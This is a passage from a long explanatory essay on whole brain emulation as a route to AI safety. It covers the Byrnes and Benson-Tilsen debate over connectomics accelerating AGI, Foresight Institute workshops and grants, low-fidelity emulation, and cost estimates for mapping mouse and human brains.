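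In machine learning terms, the cortex resembles the part of a system that learns how to get rewards, and the Steering Subsystem resembles the part that decides what counts as a reward. An engineer can build a very capable learner with a crude reward, such as points in a game. Byrnes says researchers mostly ignore the question of what a good reward would be because they can make progress without answering it. Nobody is likely to answer it by accident on the way to AGI, so somebody has to work on it deliberately. The answer should give little help to anyone who only wants a more powerful system. If some people are kind because of circuits that make other people's feelings matter to them, understanding those circuits might help engineers build an AI that is kind for similar reasons.

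Biologists are learning about these circuits slowly. By Byrnes's count, a handful of specialist laboratories carefully describe about ten of the neuron groups each year. If there are 3,000, finishing at that rate would take 300 years. A connectome would show which groups connect to which. That wouldn't identify the circuits behind compassion, but it would let the laboratories study the most promising groups first, so a whole-brain map is one of the projects Byrnes is most enthusiastic about. He says he played some part in a policy essay in favour of connectomics that a White House document on research priorities later cited.

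The same map would include the cortex, but Byrnes thinks it would reveal little there that AI developers can't already learn. The cortex repeats similar patterns of wiring, so a laboratory with a small grant can study one patch in detail. Thousands of papers have done so, and biologists already have gene expression atlases for the cell types of the mouse cortex and the MICrONS wiring map. A connectome also records the brain at only one moment. In principle it might show what an animal knew when it died, but not how it worked out something new, and language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge.

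Byrnes also thinks that running a brain without understanding it is impractical. He says the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 arcade game *Pong* in real time by simulating every transistor in the machine, while someone who understands the game's logic can reproduce it on almost any computer. The comparison is a little too strong for brains, because the computing power needed depends on the level of detail. Shiu's simple model of the fly brain made mostly correct predictions, although nobody fully understands the algorithms it runs. But it can't learn, and Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen both worry most about the ability to learn.

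### Where the two men ended up

Benson-Tilsen said that his argument isn't mainly about projects that only map wiring. He doesn't think a connectome alone would produce an emulation, and he "a little bit" believes that connectomics might do more good than harm. He wasn't sure that existing mouse data settles the matter, because human cortex might contain something new. He also thinks that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build, which he considers a strong reason against publishing one.

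They disagreed more about how much to trust people who offer to trade a little AI progress for a lot of safety. Benson-Tilsen thinks that the trade has usually gone badly, and that grantmakers couldn't tell in advance which projects would do harm. He compared them to a buyer at a used-car lot that probably has a good car, who should go elsewhere because he can't tell which one it is. Byrnes replied that people have to examine each argument, or they'll make the same mistake as those who dismiss every warning of disaster because earlier prophecies failed. Benson-Tilsen thinks that dismissal is a fairly reasonable starting point until somebody makes a convincing case. Byrnes said that a rule against any work that might speed up AI even slightly would exclude the MIRI paper Benson-Tilsen had co-written. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and said that the paper probably shouldn't have been published.

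He also doubted that studying the drive circuits would teach anyone enough to justify the risk. He said work on rewards may be safe because it avoids the central question of how intelligence works. But a mind that can rewrite itself may not keep the values it started with, and he thinks nobody can understand what values are without understanding what makes them last. Byrnes considers this standard unnecessary, since parents can't guarantee what their descendants will do with the world and don't call that a failure if they raised decent people. Benson-Tilsen answered that descendants are human to begin with, while an AI built from scratch has to get its values from somewhere. This is a good answer as far as it goes, but it's also a reason to find out where humans get their values.

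They also disagree about timing. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it further. In that case, a small acceleration is a real loss. As a rough illustration, he wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of making AI safe. Byrnes puts the chance that AGI is more than 20 years away at somewhat below half, and doesn't expect anyone to stop basic research everywhere. He expects a bare-bones human connectome in about 2040, or after 2050 if money is short. In either case he would start now, because researchers would need years to make sense of the data.

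Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen both say that an organisation aiming for a complete human emulation would be harmful by default, and both see the cortex's learning algorithm as the most dangerous thing it could uncover. They stopped discussing connectomics without settling the question. A funder persuaded by Byrnes could still partly address Benson-Tilsen's worry by paying to map the hypothalamus and nearby regions first.

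### How much AI borrows from the brain

The size of $H$ depends partly on how much AI developers learn from neuroscience, and recently they seem to have learned very little. A 2026 memo on emulation and AI safety sorted 20 important ideas in machine learning by how much they drew on brain research. It lists two with a strong connection, the original idea of a neural network (1958) and the convolutional networks used for images (1989). Five have a weak connection and 13 have none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even the weak connections may overstate neuroscience's contribution. Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning in 1988, and almost ten years later Wolfram Schultz reported that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way.

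The memo then estimates how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation. Let $T$ be the number of years until AGI, $f$ the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, $S$ the world's annual spending on neuroscience relevant to computation, and $I$ the new investment. Over $T$ years neuroscience contributes $fT$ years' worth of progress, and the investment makes up $I/(ST)$ of the spending, so

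$$\text{years saved} = fT \times \frac{I}{ST} = \frac{fI}{S}$$

The date of AGI doesn't affect the result. A later date leaves more progress for neuroscience to contribute to, but it also makes $100 million a smaller share of total spending, and these two effects cancel out.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress ($f$) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant spending ($I/S$) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
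| Years saved | 0.0005 | 0.0021 | 0.01 |
| Days saved | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The author's most likely value for $f$ is zero. The 3% is an average that allows for surprises, and the 10% assumes a 20% chance per decade of a brain-inspired breakthrough worth five years of progress, which averages one year of progress per decade. The memo's table labels the result as days per year of waiting, but the derivation gives a total number of days. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the appendix that contains the calculation. The memo's figures for neuroscience spending range from about $0.5 billion to $4 billion a year, partly because they cover different kinds of research. With $f$ at 3%, that range gives a result between a quarter of a day and just over two days, so the inconsistency hardly matters.

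The method's more serious weakness is that it treats a dollar for emulation like an average dollar for neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen objects that emulation research aims directly at the algorithms that make people intelligent. He accepts that AI has taken few ideas from neuroscience so far, but he thinks this is because neuroscientists haven't yet had much worth taking. If he is right, the past is a poor guide to the effects of a project that gets close to those algorithms. The central estimate of 0.8 days is equivalent to roughly a 1 in 2,400 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected acceleration would be about 18 days. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, though the second looks high for $100 million spent while most of the work still consists of mapping insect brains and fragments of mouse brain.

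Some investors now think the brain has a lot left to offer AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), relaying a report in Wired, the start-up Flourish raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Five weeks earlier, Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) had described talks at that valuation and named the founder as Thomas Reardon, who led work on Meta's Neural Band. The valuation therefore has better support than the sum raised, though Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and the terms weren't final. Flourish wants to build AI that uses much less power than large language models. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of its neuroscientists as saying that the company will collect data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

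The Astera Institute, a research organisation co-founded by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has similar plans and more money. Astera (2025) promised more than $600 million over ten years to its neuroscience programme, led by Doris Tsao, and expects the principles her group finds to guide the design of AI. McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion in the coming decade to brain-inspired AGI under Dileep George, who came from Google DeepMind.

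These projects make Benson-Tilsen's second premise much easier to believe, since well-funded groups are now looking for the kind of result that emulation research would produce. They also make a $100 million emulation programme less important to the outcome, because Flourish and Astera will look for the brain's algorithms whether or not anyone funds the programme. Benson-Tilsen replies that a determined team trying something most people think impossible might get further than those groups, and that its results would then leak.

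Byrnes, who was a research fellow at Astera when he gave his podcast talk, worries about projects of this kind. He thinks many researchers who are trying to replace language models with something more powerful sincerely believe they are making AI safer, and will convince their friends and regulators too. McCaleb says in his announcement that the $1 billion will speed up "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". A proposal to map the circuits behind human kindness would probably use similar language, so a grantmaker would have to judge both projects by what their data could be used for.

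## Foresight Institute's workshops and low-fidelity emulation

The Foresight Institute makes such judgements with far less money than Astera. It began in 1986 with an interest in machines built from single molecules, and it supports research that it considers too early or too interdisciplinary for established institutions. Since 2023 it has run workshops and given grants on brain emulation. It has also promoted *low-fidelity* (lo-fi) emulation, a cheaper substitute that does not use a full synapse-level scan.

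### Shorter forecasts

Earlier discussions mostly assumed that emulation was far off, while opinions about when AGI would arrive varied widely. By 2023 many people expected AGI much sooner. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on that May's meeting near Oxford, gives this change as the organisers' reason for returning to the subject. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons recalls 2023 as the year he first heard people seriously discuss running a brain on a computer.

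People became more interested in emulation because they expected AGI sooner, even though emulation is slow to develop. Suppose emulation would arrive in 2060 without a large effort and in 2040 with one. The effort changes which comes first only if AGI arrives between those dates. If AGI arrives in 2070, emulation is first anyway, and if it arrives in 2032, the effort is too late. Someone who moves their AGI forecast from 2070 to 2050 therefore gains a reason to fund emulation, but someone who moves it to 2032 doesn't.

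The first of Foresight's three conditions is that AGI must not be extremely close. Low-fidelity emulation is attractive mainly because it could deliver something useful by 2032, which would help even people who expect AGI very soon.

### The Oxfordshire workshop

Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, and Sandberg chaired the workshop on 22 and 23 May 2023. About thirty people from neuroscience, neurotechnology, AI and AI safety attended, including Koene, Hayworth, Hanson, Song and Zanichelli. Foresight ran the workshop alongside a London conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Foresight wanted the movement's ideas, including differential technological development, to reach scientists. In an informal survey, participants disagreed about when AGI would arrive, but many thought it could be soon.

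The talks on technology differed mainly over how much of the brain a hurried project could leave out. David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, presented a plan for uploading within ten years. He ruled out two popular methods, *neural dust* (tiny implanted sensors that communicate by ultrasound) and electron microscopy of tissue stained for fats. He preferred expansion microscopy, with fluorescent antibodies to mark the receptors at each synapse. Machines would slice the brain and send the slices to many microscopes in parallel, and AI would estimate the model's settings from the images. Researchers would check the results against experiments on slices of human brain and on organoids, which are small lab-grown clusters of brain tissue. He acknowledged that nerve fibres would be hard to trace this way. Song suggested that a human upload might be possible even sooner, within five years, which would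 mean 2028.

Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, objected that the earlier speakers had ignored glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which he said make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. Glial cells do many different jobs, contribute to computation and change shape, but nobody has good computational models of them. Barry Bentley, who leads a bioengineering research group, made a similar complaint about signals that travel outside synapses. He said that in worms, only about 1% of neuron pairs with linked activity have a synapse between them.

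Dalrymple's plan could meet part of Bentley's objection, because antibodies can mark receptors wherever they are, but a model would still need rules for how chemicals spread between cells. Worms are so small that a chemical released in one place may reach much of the nervous system, so the figure for mammals could be quite different. Better images would do less to answer Jolivet's objection, since a scan would show the shapes of glial cells but not what they do. At the end of the workshop, one group proposed building models that included glial cells and signalling outside synapses, and estimated that a complete one would take 50 years. If a useful emulation needs all of that, no ten-year plan will work. Dalrymple's plan depends on AI learning the combined effect of these processes from examples, without anyone modelling each one.

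Lisa Thiergart, who worked at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, warned against hurrying. She had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. She thought emulation might help with alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that people find acceptable, but expected regulation and moral concerns to slow emulation down. She also wanted people to keep technical insights about emulation confidential. Foresight published recordings of the talks, which was reasonable for general overviews but would be a poor way to handle those insights. The workshop didn't settle who should decide what to keep confidential.

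### Six thousand dollars in grants

The participants then divided into groups, proposed eight projects and voted. Foresight gave development grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 to the top three.

The winning group wanted to write a survey comparing methods of imaging neurons, synapses and membrane proteins in fixed tissue, so that funders could choose which to develop. Its $3,000 was for a follow-up workshop to write the survey. The runners-up planned to find the simplest set of neurons that holds a memory, copy it into software and check that the memory was still there. Their $2,000 paid one contributor to write a full experimental plan and submit it for funding. The remaining $1,000 went towards a map of how *brain-computer interfaces* (BCIs), devices that let a brain exchange signals directly with a computer, might reduce the risk from AI.

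These sums could pay for planning but not for research, and there is little evidence of what they led to. Rao's (2024) report on the next year's meeting, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, doesn't follow up on the three projects. By then Logan Collins of Washington University, who had attended in 2023, had written a preprint with colleagues comparing technologies for imaging whole brains. This is close to what the winning group proposed, but Rao doesn't connect it with the grant. The project closest to the runners-up's plan is the Brain Emulation Challenge, which Koene presented in 2024 and which uses artificial tissue. Rao doesn't mention a finished map of BCIs for AI safety.

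Participants had also agreed to update the 2008 Oxford roadmap in time for the 2024 workshop, but by then the group responsible still expected to need a few more months.

A plan to upload a mouse from recordings of its life came sixth in the vote and received nothing. Within a year, Foresight announced a $1 million prize for this kind of work.

### Berkeley, 2024

More than sixty people attended the next workshop, held in Berkeley, California, on 21 and 22 May 2024. They included Benson-Tilsen, McCaleb, Shiu and Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The attendees compared four ways neuroscience might make advanced AI safer.

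| Route | What it would produce | A risk that participants listed | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity emulation | A digital human brain based on detailed biology | AGI might arrive first | About 10 years of research; about 5 to build the first |
| Lo-fi emulation | A model trained on behaviour and brain recordings | Too little data, and unreliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations | 4 years for a mouse, 7 for a human |
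| BCIs | People better able to work with AI or keep up with it | More capable people might also build unsafe AGI faster | More than 5 years |
| Prosocial AI | AI trained to have something like human empathy | AI that understands feelings without caring about them | 3 years |

Rao describes the estimates as ballpark figures that not all participants agreed on. The lo-fi figures are especially uncertain. The working group on lo-fi emulation thought a comprehensive model of a human might take 20 years, almost three times the estimate in the joint comparison. If the longer figure is right, lo-fi emulation of people is no faster than high-fidelity emulation.

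Each group at the workshop made proposals, but the workshop did not rank the four routes. The high-fidelity group, made up of Zanichelli, Michael Andregg (who now runs Eon Systems) and Isaak Freeman, recommended developing several imaging techniques at once. It considered its route safer than lo-fi emulation, though it thought combining the two could help. The lo-fi group wanted open data. Juan Benet, the founder of the software company Protocol Labs, called for the whole field to share data rapidly and compared the effort he had in mind to the Apollo missions and the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project was secret, which makes it an awkward model for open sharing. Benet's proposal also conflicts with the confidentiality that Thiergart had asked for a year earlier. Other participants warned that even a new roadmap could do harm by committing researchers to one approach too soon.

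### How to build a lo-fi emulation

A lo-fi emulation is a model trained to match a person's or animal's behaviour or brain recordings without a full synapse-level scan. In an early appeal for donations, the Foresight Institute gave the example of training a model on video of an organism's whole life, without any data from its brain. Its late 2024 notice, *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*, includes both behavioural and neural data in the definition.

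The 2023 proposal for a mouse shows how the work might go. Researchers would film the mouse and record sound throughout its life. They would choose the general design of an artificial neural network, using what biologists know about how brains are wired, and train it to predict what the mouse does next. If they had also recorded its brain, as Catalin Mitelut of New York University plans to do with rodents, the network could learn to predict the recordings too. In its simplest form, training would look for the settings $\theta$ that make this quantity as small as possible:

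$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid \text{past up to } t) \; + \; \lambda \sum_t \lVert r_t - \hat{r}_t \rVert^2$$

Here $a_t$ is what the mouse did at moment $t$, and the first sum is large when the model gave that action a low probability. The recorded brain activity is $r_t$ and the model's prediction of it is $\hat{r}_t$, so the second sum measures how badly the model matches the brain. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this mismatch counts. With video alone, $\lambda$ is zero.

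To test the model, researchers would give it and the living mouse, by then two years old, the same unfamiliar tasks and compare their reactions. They would then scan the mouse's brain and check whether the model and the wiring were functionally equivalent. This second test is much stricter than comparing behaviour, but it requires the expensive scan that lo-fi emulation was meant to avoid.

One animal probably can't supply enough data. Patrick Mineault, who builds AI models of the brain, told the Berkeley workshop that the field may have close to the amount of neural data it needs, about a million hours of recordings. He counted this as a trillion *tokens*, the small units of data on which such models train. A mouse that lives for two years could supply at most 17,520 hours, less than 2% of that. Builders would probably have to train a general model on many animals and then adjust it to one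 of them, so the result would reflect mice in general much more than that particular mouse. Mineault said that comparing recordings from different animals is still difficult, though researchers are learning to match up their neurons.

The method saves a lot of time because researchers don't have to scan the whole brain, trace neurons, or work out the rules for each type of neuron. It can use the same training methods and hardware as language models. The subject also stays alive, so researchers can keep comparing it with the model, which they can't do after a destructive scan.

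The builders of a lo-fi emulation give up any assurance that the model works the way the brain does. By the definitions that Zanichelli and colleagues use, it is a simulation unless someone shows that its inner workings match the brain's. It resembles the model trained on a woman's diary, but it is trained on much richer data. Neural recordings help somewhat by ruling out models that produce the right behaviour with the wrong neural activity, but they cover only a small fraction of the brain's neurons.

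### A minute and a week

Suppose a woman wears a camera and microphone for a year, with an implant that records a small part of her brain. Her friends can't tell the resulting model from her in a one-minute conversation. For several reasons, it probably wouldn't do nearly as well over a week.

Small errors add up. Say that in 99.9% of waking minutes the model stays within the range of what she might have done. A week contains about 6,720 waking minutes, so if the errors are independent, the chance of getting through it without a lapse is

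$$0.999^{6720} \approx 0.0012$$

or about one in 800. For an even chance, the model could lapse only about once in 9,700 minutes. Many lapses would be harmless, such as an odd choice of lunch. Others would change everything that followed, such as breaking a promise she would have kept.

The training data also contain the fewest examples of the behavior that matters most. A year of recording has about 350,000 waking minutes but only 52 weeks, so the model would have many examples of how she answers a question and very few of how she changes her mind. If she discovers on Monday that a colleague has falsified the results of a safety test, the model might reproduce her shock and her first reply perfectly. By Friday, though, she will have slept on it, remembered a similar case from years ago and decided whether to report him, and the recordings may include nothing like that.

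A high-fidelity emulation with fixed synapses would also fail this test within days, but researchers could trace the failure to a missing update rule and look for that rule in living tissue. When a lo-fi model fails, they can only guess which training examples it lacked or whether its network had the wrong design.

A minute is enough for some purposes. An experiment on how the visual system responds to a moving pattern takes seconds, and the model doesn't need to replicate any particular mouse. Mineault hopes such models will speed up neuroscience, because researchers can observe every part of a virtual brain, repeat an experiment exactly, and remove a component to see what changes, while using fewer animals.

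The safety argument requires an emulated person who could supervise powerful AI with good judgement for months, in situations that no one had recorded. A low-fidelity model of someone who has never had great power would contain no examples of how she behaves with it. A faithful copy of her brain would at least respond with her own mechanisms, while a low-fidelity copy would have to extrapolate from its training data. Participants at the Berkeley workshop listed unreliable behaviour outside that data among the main weaknesses of low-fidelity emulation. They also listed the abuse of large collections of personal data, and the chance of creating models that suffer without anyone being able to tell.

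Supporters could answer that the model doesn't have to be her, only more humanlike than the current alternative, a large language model trained on human writing and perhaps adjusted with thousands of her own answers. To justify the extra expense, researchers could train two models of the same person, one with brain recordings and one without, and see which better predicted her choices in situations new to both models. If the recordings didn't improve the predictions, a lo-fi emulation would be an ordinary AI model of one person's behaviour.

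### Brain models as a source of lessons

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues set out a different use for such models in NeuroAI for AI Safety, a roadmap published in late 2024. The roadmap covers emulation alongside other approaches, such as training AI systems on brain data and using neuroscientists' methods to examine how AI works. Its *embodied digital twins*, models trained on brain activity and behaviour and connected to simulated bodies, are close to lo-fi emulation. It also includes biophysically detailed models, which, like whole brain emulation, start from the biology of cells and their connections.

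Foresight's lo-fi plans are to create humanlike software that would itself be the safer AI. The roadmap instead proposes studying how brains cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without getting hurt and cooperate, then applying the lessons to other AI systems. This requires far less fidelity, since a model that is accurate for a minute can still show how a circuit handles a surprise. However, Benson-Tilsen's objection applies more strongly to this approach, because the lessons are meant for use in ordinary AI.

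Later work gives some reason for concern. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety*, the abstract of a short talk, mentions Mineault and colleagues' suggestion that brain-inspired AI might be safer. Its example of current progress is a 2026 experiment in which Short and colleagues used human brain waves to change how much weight a language model's internal layers gave to each part of the input. This one small experiment improved the model's performance but provided no evidence about safety.

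### From emulation to interfaces

The first workshop's title mentioned only whole brain emulation. By 2024 the title put brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) first, and later that year Foresight named its grant area "neurotech to integrate with or compete against AGI". About 60 people attended Foresight's *Neurotechnology Workshop* in San Francisco in October 2025, including staff from the BCI companies Neuralink, Synchron, Paradromics, Science, and Merge Labs. Sumner Norman, who had spoken about BCIs in 2023 as a Caltech researcher, was now with Merge.

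Between 2023 and 2025, the programme changed less than the guest list. In 2023, two of the 21 talks had BCIs in their titles. Foresight Institute's *2025 BCI WBE AGI Workshop* lists 18 sessions. Four were about implants or interfaces, and five were about mapping or simulating brains, including one on putting an emulation roadmap into practice. Boyden, whose laboratory had worked with Nectome until 2018, gave a talk on the technological path to simulating a whole brain.

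The safety argument for BCIs differs from the one for emulation because it doesn't require copying a mind. Advocates hope that people with better access to computers could understand AI, work with it or compete with it. Companies are already testing implants in patients, which probably makes BCIs easier to discuss with investors and officials than uploading. But BCIs aren't obviously a quicker route to safe AI. Rao's report calls them expensive, slow and risky for that purpose, and the participants estimated that BCIs were more than five years away. Jan Kirchner of OpenAI warned the same workshop that people connected directly to AI might still be in danger from it.

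In 2026 emulation lost its separate meeting. Foresight Institute's list of events, *Workshops*, includes no neurotechnology workshop for that year. Foresight's *AI for Frontier & Meta Science*, held in San Francisco from 28 to 30 September, grouped emulation with BCIs and brain-inspired AI as one of three themes. The other two were longevity and nanotechnology, and better tools for science. Foresight now presented AI as a way to make progress on emulation, whereas in 2023 it had presented emulation mainly as a protection against AI. It also asked what AI and neuroscience could learn from each other. Dileep George, who leads Astera's work on brain-inspired AGI, spoke at the meeting. Anyone who shares Benson-Tilsen's fears would see a meeting between emulation researchers and people building brain-inspired AGI as a likely place for leaks.

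### Foresight's grants and who pays

Foresight opened its AI safety grants in August 2023. They covered neurotechnology, computer security, and ways for many AI systems and people to coexist safely. Its first 10 projects received $440,000 in total. It judged another 12 applications worth supporting but couldn't afford them. Most of the money came from a donor who gives about $1 million a year and whom Foresight doesn't name in its appeal.

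Three grant recipients presented work on emulation in Berkeley. Mitelut's grant was to model rodent behaviour and develop a kind of Turing test to check whether a model could be mistaken for the animal it copied. Collins was developing expansion X-ray microscopy, which swells brain tissue and images it with the intense X-rays of a particle accelerator. He hoped that one such facility could eventually scan a human brain in about a year. Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey was simulating how a brain grows from a single precursor cell, aiming to produce a realistic adult brain without scanning one. Rao doesn't give the size of each grant.

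| Date | Money Foresight offered per year, all areas |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About $1 million |
| November 2024 | $1.5–2 million |
| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million |
| 2026 | About $3 million |

The 2025 figure comes from Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), which also puts typical grants at $10,000 to over $300,000. An event notice, *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop*, gives $5 million a year for neurotechnology alone, but that is almost certainly the total for every area. The 2026 figure is less reliable because it comes from Granted AI, a directory that republishes calls for applications. The table therefore shows the most that emulation could have received, and its actual share was smaller.

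Foresight also proposed a $20 million programme of quick grants and a grand prize for whole brain emulation, and was still seeking donors for it in 2024. The part it announced was a $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse brain. Foresight said in its 2025 notice that it was administering the prize, and its chief of strategy, Niamh Peren, gave a talk about it at an evening event, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neuro Salon Series*. Foresight doesn't appear to have published rules or named a winner.

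Sponsors and ticket sales help pay for the workshops. In 2024 the sponsors were Protocol Labs and AE Studio, a software company that works on BCIs and AI safety, and their money subsidised junior researchers. Benet of Protocol Labs gave a talk on what neurotechnology needs in order to make AI safe, and two AE Studio employees joined the working group on prosocial AI. For the 2026 workshop Foresight charged for admission and sold sponsorships from $10,000, with those of $15,000 or more including a presentation slot. Nothing suggests that sponsors chose the topics, but a BCI company with investors can afford a slot much more easily than a laboratory mapping a mouse's brain.

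## What an emulation programme would cost

Foresight has never offered more than about $5.5 million in a single year across all the fields it supports. Recent estimates for mapping one mouse brain start at about $100 million. Estimates for a human brain run from under $100 million to around $100 billion, partly because people disagree about how fast the equipment will improve and partly because they count different costs.

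An emulation programme would have to pay for four kinds of work. *Scanning* means preparing, cutting and imaging the tissue. *Tracing and proofreading* turn the images into a wiring map and correct its mistakes. *Functionalization* supplies the rules that the model's neurons follow. *Running* the emulation requires computers for as long as it operates. Each new person would need their own scan and map, but human neurons probably follow much the same rules in everybody, so a programme might pay for most of functionalization only once.

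Few estimates cover every part of an emulation programme. At the 2023 workshop near Oxford, Jacob Cannell of the computing company Vast.ai divided the cost of an emulation into scanning, imaging and running. The Foresight Institute's summary of his talk does not list functionalization separately. Cannell argued that emulation would make economic sense only if its total cost were no higher than that of AGI.

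### Mapping a mouse

Later estimates for the mouse mostly start from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report on the wiring map alone by Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research. By Schons's summary of its figures, imaging would cost $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes busy for about five years, human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole job could take 17 years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) takes a third figure from the same report, about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons automatically.

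Wellcome estimated that proofreading would take roughly 100,000 person-years, so its cost range implies $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. Across 70 million neurons, that is $100–300 and about three hours per neuron. Schons gives a much higher estimate for rodents, about $1,000 per neuron for proofreading alone, or $70 billion for a mouse. Wellcome's average may be lower because it includes many small, simple neurons that take little time to check, but even at Wellcome's estimate, proofreading is by far the largest expense.

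Better software had already cut this work dramatically for the fruit fly. In 2018 it took people an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct a fly neuron, and by 2021 proofreading one took about 19 minutes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing program trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When it considers joining two fragments, it scores whether the result would have the branches, curves and proportions of a real neuron, and rejects joins that wouldn't. Schons estimates that this cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. Applied to Wellcome's range, the saving gives

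$$\frac{\$7\text{–}21\ \text{billion}}{80} \approx \$90\text{–}260\ \text{million}$$

which is close to the cost of imaging. Schons also gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. At Wellcome's implied wages, that comes to $260–780 million. The two calculations disagree by a factor of three, but both put proofreading in the hundreds of millions of dollars instead of the billions.

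Payne, who works at E11 Bio, hopes that its protein barcodes will remove most of the proofreading, that light microscopes will do the imaging for a tenth of the price, and that more efficient software will trace neurons for a tenth to a hundredth of Wellcome's estimate. He expects these savings together to cut the cost at least a hundredfold, which would bring a total of $8–22 billion down to $80–220 million. After that, another mouse might cost tens of millions, or perhaps as little as $10 million. Schons's essay gives about $100 million and five years in one place, and the low hundreds of millions for a first mouse in another.

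E11 had tested this method only on small pieces of tissue when Payne wrote, and it is looking for partners to fund and scale it up. Zanichelli and colleagues make the more limited claim that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging for volumes of around a cubic millimetre. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger. Payne also reports that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so he wants software to compress them as they come off the microscope. However, any detail lost in compression will be missing if someone later wants to trace the brain again with better software.

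The largest public project, which the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023, is more modest than these forecasts. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

### The price per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues track progress by the full cost of reconstructing one neuron, from preparing the tissue to correcting the map. In 2025 dollars, that cost fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. Dividing a project's budget by the number of neurons in the brain to be mapped gives the cost per neuron it would need to reach.

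| Budget for the wiring map | Price per neuron, mouse | Price per neuron, human |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $14 | $0.01 |
| $10 billion | $140 | $0.12 |
| $100 billion | $1,400 | $1.16 |

The team has used different thresholds for what is affordable. In their short summary, Zanichelli and colleagues project a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030 and set the threshold for a human connectome at $100 billion. Schons's essay uses thresholds of $1 billion and $10 billion. At $1 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $86 billion, which is below the summary's threshold but more than eight times the higher of the essay's two.

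The trend is also a weak guide to human brains, because its data come from a worm, a fly and a fish. Expert reviewers took more than 3.5 hours to check each neuron in a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, checking 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million person-years. If checking were eighty times faster, it would still take nearly two million person-years, so mapping a human brain is infeasible unless software does almost all the checking.

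Schons assumes that the first human connectome would cost 1,000 times as much as a mouse connectome. At today's prices for microscopes and storage, that gives about $100 billion for the first and tens of billions for each later one. Readers can try their own numbers in the Budget Guesstimator, an online calculator by Zanichelli and colleagues for the cost and timing of emulation projects. The calculator can't show how much data an emulation needs, which is the most important figure and is still unknown.

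### Scanning a human brain

The 2026 memo that estimated how far emulation research might speed up AI, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, also gives a detailed estimate for scanning. It counts in *scope-years*, the work of one microscope running for one year. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains $5 \times 10^{17}$ cubes 10 nanometres on a side. The best electron microscopes record up to 200 million a second:

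$$\frac{5 \times 10^{17}}{2 \times 10^{8}} = 2.5 \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} \approx 80\ \text{years}$$

So a mouse takes about 80 scope-years, or 20 microscopes for four years. The memo's author writes as though someone had already done this, but it is a projection. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger:

$$80 \times 2{,}400 \approx 190{,}000\ \text{scope-years}$$

Other estimates are close. Wellcome's 20 microscopes running for five years would scale up to 240,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite 30,000 microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years.

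Each machine costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and maintaining it over its three-to-five-year working life costs about as much again. If a machine lasts four years, the job needs about 48,000 of them, for a total of between $48 billion and $950 billion. The memo's round figure of $100 billion is near the bottom of that range and assumes fairly cheap machines.

Expansion microscopy looks worse at first. The dense method that Tavakoli and colleagues used on mouse cortex scanned a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take roughly 900,000 scope-years. But they used an ordinary microscope that nobody had optimised for the purpose. A newer design, ExA-SPIM, records 56 times as fast, though so far at a resolution too coarse for tracing every fibre. If engineers could combine its speed with the detail of the dense method,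 the total would fall to

$$\frac{900{,}000}{56} \approx 16{,}000\ \text{scope-years}$$

These microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so 16,000 of them would cost $2.8–4 billion and image a brain in a year. The memo uses the upper figure, which is a twenty-fifth of its estimate for electron microscopy. Elsewhere it gives about $1 billion, because 4,000 microscopes could do the same job in four years.

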